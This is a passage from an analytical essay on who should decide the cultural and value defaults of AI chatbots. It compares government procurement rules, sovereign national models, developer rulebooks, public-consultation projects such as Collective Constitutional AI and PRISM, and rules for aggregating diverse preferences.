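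Agencies don't use a single wording. The General Services Administration, which arranges many federal purchases, proposed a contract clause based on the principles. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to produce models that give accurate answers and prioritize objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

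But the clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026, also lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. The agency could therefore still enforce the ban it removed, with fewer written limits on what counts as ideology. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies where it applies.

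The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that, in a memo of 20 October, it told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language they could adapt to each purchase. So a developer may have to meet different descriptions of neutrality for two parts of the same government.

### Models built for a country or region

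A government can also support a sovereign model, which a state or region controls and which represents its language and norms well. How much such a model reduces reliance on foreign companies depends partly on who did the original training.

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the more independent examples. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch and released it in September 2025. They chose the data, which cover more than 1,000 languages, and excluded websites that had opted out. They also published the training methods, so outsiders can check many of their choices. But coverage of a language such as Romansh does not by itself show that the model gives better advice to speakers of that language.

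India has tried both routes. The company Sarvam, with government support, first adapted a model from the French company Mistral and released the result in May 2025. Sarvam reported an average gain of about 20% over the original on tests in Indian languages. Those tests mainly measured knowledge and skill in the languages, so the gain is weak evidence that the model understands family duties in Tamil Nadu. Sarvam later trained larger models from scratch.

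AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first versions of SEA-LION from scratch but built later ones on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. For the later versions, those companies made most of the early choices about data, and the Singaporean team added material in Southeast Asian languages. The team decides what to add for Indonesia or Vietnam, though voters in neither country chose the team.

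Adapting a foreign model can change its cultural defaults, as it did with the Portuguese version of Llama. But the original Llama improved even more when the prompt named the country. A country that mainly wants better defaults may therefore get much of the benefit from a short instruction, at almost no cost.

A short instruction wouldn't protect the country if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the service. A downloaded model would, even if it is foreign, because the country can keep running its copy. That copy still contains the original developer's choices. To change the pretraining data, the country has to train its own model, which costs far more and may produce worse answers. The evidence from Japan suggests that extra training on local text can still help.

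State control also differs from control by the people whose culture is being represented. A national model could cover a minority language better than any foreign company's model would. But it could also leave out the minority's account of a massacre, and citizens might trust the model more because it came from their own country.

### What gives either side authority

Developers have the strongest claim to decide technical questions. They know what tuning does to a model, can test it and can fix it when it fails, as Google had to. They are also responsible for their products. But technical skill gives an engineer in San Francisco no special insight into which norms a model should follow, such as what a Ugandan daughter owes her parents.

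The people affected did not choose the developer. A company could reply that readers do not elect newspaper editors either. This is a fair answer when readers can compare many newspapers, but it is weaker when a few companies answer private questions from people in almost every country. Chatbot users also see only their own conversations, so unlike newspaper readers, they cannot see what everyone else is being told.

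Publishing a rulebook helps because outsiders can compare a model's answers with the company's stated aims, though the company can still ignore their criticism. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, is among those who welcome Anthropic's document as a contribution to transparency and accountability. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. He sensibly thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but Anthropic could name the people who decide and still keep the document flexible.

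OpenAI openly says that it writes the Model Spec and that others direct the model within the limits OpenAI sets. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) nevertheless presents the Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can "help shape". Customizing a model gives users some influence over the answers they get, but not over the limits.

A democratic government has a better claim than a developer to set limits, because voters can remove it and courts can review what it does, but that claim covers only its own citizens. If a company sells the same model to the US government and the rest of the world, a change it makes to keep a federal contract may also alter the answers given to people in Nigeria, who cannot vote in American elections. American agencies may ask vendors what they changed to comply with other governments' regulations, so a company could lose favour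 in the US for obeying another country's law.

Elections do not protect everyone within a country, either. Uganda's parliament passed the law that threatens the brother. If it also controlled the country's AI models, he would be even less likely to find advice that supported him. Okin and Narayan's warnings about leaders who define a culture to suit themselves apply to governments as much as to village elders. They apply most strongly where citizens cannot freely criticize the official version of their culture or vote out the people who wrote it.

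Rules that depend on one leader may also change quickly. Congress did not vote on the American executive order, and a later president could revoke it or redefine neutrality in the opposite direction. A developer that followed each new definition would revise its model's cultural defaults whenever the party in power changed.

Governments have the clearest authority over the models they use themselves. A ministry that answers citizens through a chatbot has to treat them fairly, so it has good reason to ask about the model's instructions and test for bias. This duty supports the American rule's limited scope and its emphasis on disclosure, though not its one-sided account of ideology. It doesn't justify letting a government decide what values every private chatbot may express, but a government can still require private companies to obey general laws against fraud or threats, which don't depend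 on an official culture.

### Whether competition is enough

With many different models, no single company or government would decide for everyone. The sister could ask ChatGPT, a Chinese model and an assistant from her church, then compare their answers. A company that ignored Ugandan users would have a reason to improve if those users could switch to a better model.

This works only if the models differ, and there is little evidence that having more companies ensures that they do. All ten models in the two map studies fell on the same side of the map of values, although they came from three companies. DeepSeek's default answers resembled those of Americans despite China's rules. Companies often train on the same public text, and a sovereign model built from Llama or Qwen keeps many of the original model's defaults. Countries could add more variety by paying for data that existing models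 lack than by releasing slightly altered copies under their own names.

Users also have to notice a difference before they can choose. They can easily tell when a model writes bad Swahili, but a slant in its advice is harder to see. Participants in the autocomplete experiments mostly missed a slant that researchers had deliberately introduced. Public rulebooks and independent tests would make models easier to compare, as would requiring companies to disclose changes they make at a government's request.

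Competition can even reward companies for pandering to users. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a company could win customers in Uganda by telling parents what they want to hear about a gay son, even though this would do nothing for the son.

Governments can also limit the choices a market offers. China's rules apply to every AI service offered to the public in the country, so a citizen who switches between approved chatbots faces the same political limits. Elsewhere, an employer or school may choose among competing models for everyone, and the people who have to use the chosen model get a say only if the institution asks them.

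## Letting communities and publics decide

Since 2023, companies and researchers have asked members of the public how a model should behave. By contrast, a school that asks its pupils which chatbot to use lets them choose only among finished products. Asking the public also goes further than a community's control of its own stories and recordings, because it concerns the answers everyone gets.

### Voting on a model's rules

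In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let Americans write a constitution for a chatbot, which is a list of principles for training it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements after voting 30 times. The organizers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ideas.

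They did not simply adopt the most popular statements. A program sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement backed by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and pass. A statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would have about the same overall support, but it would score 0.60 and fail.

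*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this, but only for minorities that vote differently on many statements, because the program can't detect the others. If a religious minority made up 5% of each group and unanimously rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.90.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of BBQ, the test of stereotyping, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

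Both were research models, but Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this project, so the vote did change a deployed model slightly. For its newer constitution, Anthropic got help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

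### What people prefer and what models offer

People can also judge models' answers instead of rules. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of ratings that anyone can use in training. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated each answer on a sliding scale. They chose their own topics, including ones that people in their country argue about.

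The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one from the French company Mistral rose seven among those in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four, so whichever model a company picked, a large share of people would have preferred another.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the average American did at least as well as when the 100 were representative, but people who weren't white did worse, which a company that tracked only the average would miss.

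Participants disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread, whereas most thought accuracy very important. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. PRISM did not itself change a deployed model, but any developer can train on its data.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, examines whether models offer people enough variety to choose from. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four possible answers to each. Typically, two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was a Llama model's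 usual answer. For a user struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might mention the support of faith and another that healing takes time.

Preferences varied widely within every country, with most people near the middle. The researchers then sent the same requests to 21 models. In English, the models almost always gave secular answers that stressed self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

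The 41% overstates how well the models match people's preferences in one way, because it includes people whose preferences were more secular than any model's answers. It may also understate the match, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the Llama answer, and in those cases a model's usual answer suited the person best. People also chose from prepared texts, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o judged the results, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

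The usual way of collecting ratings has a flaw. If all four answers to a grieving user are secular, a religious rater can't express a preference for a prayer. When models generated the four answers separately, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write all four at once, with diverse values.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In their tests on the PRISM requests, training on more varied answers made it much easier to move a model towards a chosen set of values. They do not name a deployed model that the dataset has changed.

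### Global Dialogues and OpenAI's consultation

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, which consults about 1,000 people roughly every two months. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, describes the method in a case study for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants. The project sets quotas by region, so that a region with 8.5% of the world's people supplies 8.5% of the sample. Participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers in half-hour online sessions, which are offered in seven languages.

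The published results need some care because accounts of them differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. The project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds, gives 37% for a nearly identical statement and 58% for the share of people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Banks reports that 58% trust their chatbot and 30% trust their representatives. Some of these differences may reflect different rounds, but a government that read only one account could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

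The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere and several governments have used the results, mainly to check their assumptions and plan tests of models. It also says that tests on Weval, its platform where outside experts and community groups can write their own tests, influenced how companies tuned and released models. The project doesn't name any of these models or say what changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the public made.

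A consultation that OpenAI ran itself provides clearer evidence of influence. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several sensitive requests and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

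The agreement may partly come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences as well as on the rulebook. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Public input therefore changed the written rules for OpenAI's deployed models, but the company decided which changes to accept and did not check the final proposals with the participants.

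### Three ways to count the same opinions

A company with better surveys would still have to decide what to do with the results. Suppose it is choosing between two defaults for advice about marriage and knows exactly how satisfied three groups of users would be with each, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Share of users | Default A | Default B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 8 | 6 |
| Group 2 | 15% | 2 | 6 |
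| Group 3 | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| **Average, counting persons equally** | | 6.75 | 5.95 |
| **Average, counting groups equally** | | 3.67 | 5.67 |
| **Score of the worst-off group** | | 1 | 5 |

The average per person under default A is 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 6.75, which is higher than under default B. Default B does better under the other two rules.

Counting people equally follows the utilitarian view that everyone's satisfaction matters to the same degree, so a small gain for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few. Here, a two-point gain for each person in the majority outweighs a four-point loss for each of the others.

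Counting groups equally resembles the UN General Assembly's rule of giving each country one vote, whatever its population. This makes sense if a culture has a claim to recognition beyond the claims of its individual members. But it makes each member of group 3 count 16 times as much as a member of group 1.

Protecting the worst-off group rests on the view that a gain for people who are already well served can't justify leaving others with very little. John Rawls defended a similar principle for a society's basic institutions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Applied strictly, this rule would favour B even if group 3 were one person in a million.

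There are also compromises. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) suggests that some surveys should sample groups in proportion to the square root of their size, which gives small groups more weight than their numbers alone would. If the company weighted its decision this way, the three groups would count for about 59%, 26% and 15%, and B would win by 5.85 to 5.42.

The result of counting groups equally depends on how the groups are defined. If the majority counts as four groups instead of one, the two defaults tie at 5.83. If it counts as five, A wins by 6.14 to 5.86. A researcher could split a group this way without altering anyone's opinion, for example by listing Protestant denominations separately while treating all Muslims as one group. Many people also belong to several groups at once, as a Tamil-speaking Christian in Singapore does.

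Scores on a rating scale are hard to compare between people, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because one person's 8 may express no more satisfaction than another's 6. Rankings avoid some of this problem but do not show how strongly anyone feels. In the example, a simple vote would give A 80% but would not show how badly A serves the rest.

### People the panels miss

About a third of the world's people lack meaningful internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #29 Advancing Digital Inclusion Through Segmented Monitoring*. An online panel can't reach them directly. Many other people know too little about AI to answer questions on it. *Conditional Values* (2026) reports that 4,730 of 40,960 respondents had not heard of AI, in provisional data from the new round of the World Values Survey. The American constitution project screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI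 because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

Hadfield and Konya, who used seven rounds of Global Dialogues as their test case, measure how well a sample matches a population with

representativeness = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the population. A perfect match scores 1. Global Dialogues scored about 0.99 for gender and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 when the groups combined country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79 on that last measure, because it has nearly 2,700 groups.

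A panel can also score high while seriously underrepresenting a group. If the three groups in the example held 90%, 9% and 1% of the places, the panel would score 0.90, even though the smallest group would have lost four-fifths of its places.

Researchers can correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the few people they did reach, but then a handful of answers has a large effect. After reweighting by country, gender and age, a typical round of Global Dialogues is only as informative as a random sample of 189 people. When the weights use country combined with urban or rural residence, the figure is about 96, because online panels include few rural people. In regions where Prolific has few participants, places are first come, first served for people from any country in the region, so the quota may fill without anyone from some of those countries.

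The World Values Survey is more precise because it uses large random samples, but it covers fewer countries in each round. It is also useful for questions about culture because people can answer them without knowing about AI. A farmer who has never heard of a chatbot can still say how much influence parents should have in a marriage. A developer could combine such answers with those of people who use AI, but would still have to work out what they imply for the model's advice, which the survey doesn't cover.

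### Talking before voting

Surveys usually collect the opinions people already have, while deliberation first gives people information and time to discuss it. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum's method, called Deliberative Polling. Participants read briefing materials that outside organizations had checked for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, were involved.

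People in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardized ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. They also wanted to tell the agent their preferences instead of having it infer their culture from their location or language. This is another reason for a model to ask instead of guessing, although participants were considering agents that carry out tasks, not advice on family matters.

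Deliberation can correct a weakness in OpenAI's consultation. Participants there ranked answers to particular requests and did not have to weigh principles against each other or consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. At the Stanford forum, participants were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks, but in discussion they were open to them if users could approve each action. An ordinary survey might have recorded only that they were wary.

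Whoever writes the briefing materials can influence the result of a public deliberation, and confident speakers can dominate a small group. Participants may also change their opinions because of the news rather than the discussion. To check for this, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared participants in an October 2025 forum on state AI laws with control groups, as reported in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The forum had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, enough to detect large shifts but not to represent small minorities.

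Surveys are better for finding out how common a view is, while deliberation is better for learning which compromises people would accept. Okin's worry about elders who speak for younger women also applies to a discussion group if a woman has to disagree with her father-in-law in front of him. For disputes within a culture, organizers might therefore hold separate discussions first.

### Pay and power

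PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour, and those who built Community Alignment earned $28–90, depending on their country and education. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Samiksha, a project in India, pays workers to write questions in 11 languages and judge models' answers, and has collected more than 100,000 judgements. Payment lets people who couldn't afford to volunteer take part, but it doesn't give them authority. Kirk and colleagues call participation in PRISM "thin" because contributors usually get no share of the later benefits or profits.

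Participants did not have the final say in any of these projects. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* calls OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute "committed audiences" for earlier consultations. They promised to take the public's views into account, which did not oblige them to adopt any of the public's proposals.

A company has a fair reason not to be bound completely by a panel of a thousand people, because nobody elected them and the model's other users never agreed to follow them. But before a consultation, it could commit to either adopting any proposal that passes an agreed threshold or publishing its reasons for refusing. Participants would then know what their votes could achieve, and the company could not quietly drop the results it disliked.

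Communities can gain some influence without waiting for such a promise by writing their own tests. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local civil society groups tested models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic answers, often even when the prompt included local context. The groups couldn't force a developer to fix this, but they could decide what counted as a useful answer and show that the models failed to give one.

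### Whether a fair procedure can endorse an unjust rule

Some philosophers hope a fair procedure can settle questions that moral theory cannot. Huang and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel, who argues that people aligning AI should look for principles "widely held to be fair" rather than the one true morality. If the process gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, people may accept its result even when they disagree with it.

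Suppose a representative assembly of Ugandans hears from experts, discusses the matter for a week, and 90% of its members vote that models should advise parents to throw a gay son out of the house. This process would give good evidence of what Ugandans think after reflection, but it wouldn't show that the advice is right or make it less harmful to the son.

A defender of the procedure could reply that it was unfair in this case, because gay participants could not speak openly without risking arrest. This is a strong reply, and it lets organizers rule out in advance any proposal that would silence people or endanger them for taking part. But that safeguard doesn't protect people who have no place in the assembly, such as children or foreign workers. Citizens might all have an equal chance to speak and still vote that a model should hide foreign workers' legal rights from those workers.

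Kirk and colleagues similarly ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback when one person's preference harms another. A company that adds up satisfaction scores counts the satisfaction some people get from seeing others treated badly, unless it chooses to exclude it. A value floor therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on winning each vote, such as Wiredu's test of whether people would accept the same treatment in the other person's place. Public consultation can still improve a floor by identifying omissions, as Americans did when they raised accessibility.

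### Leaving the choice to each user

A steerable model can avoid some of these conflicts by letting users choose. In the earlier example, group 1 would choose default A and the other groups would choose B. The average would be 7.55 per person and 6.33 per group, and the worst-off group would get 5. Under each of the three rules, letting users choose is at least as good as giving everyone the same default.

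This assumes that users know about the choice and make it. Suppose only half of the people who would prefer the other option switch to it. If the model starts with A, the average per person is 7.15, but half of group 3 stays at 1. If it starts with B, the average is 6.75 and nobody is below 5. The company still has to choose a default, and which one is better still depends on the rule used. OpenAI is considering several defaults based on different perspectives, but someone would have to decide what they are and which users get each one.

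Individual settings could also weaken what a community shares. A traditional phrase of condolence works only if the reader recognizes it. Suppose 70% of a community's members let their assistants use and explain the phrase, the rest prefer plainer wording, and members learn the phrase only from their assistants. If they write to each other at random, both the writer and the reader will know it in 49% of cases. Every member may have chosen sensibly, yet they can no longer rely on each other to recognize the phrase. In reality people also learn such phrases from relatives, so the danger is greatest where families no longer pass them on.

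Personal settings might also harden opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 44.5% of participants in Global Dialogues said using AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, while 4.8% said it had made them less certain. Some of those who became more certain may have checked a fact and found they were right. But a man who sets his assistant to share his religious views will hear fewer objections from it than from his relatives.

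These worries don't justify forcing a setting on people to keep a custom alive. A congregation or an association of emigrants could instead write a shared setting that members are free to adopt, change or drop. Members would have something in common without imposing it on other users, but they would first have to agree on who writes the setting.
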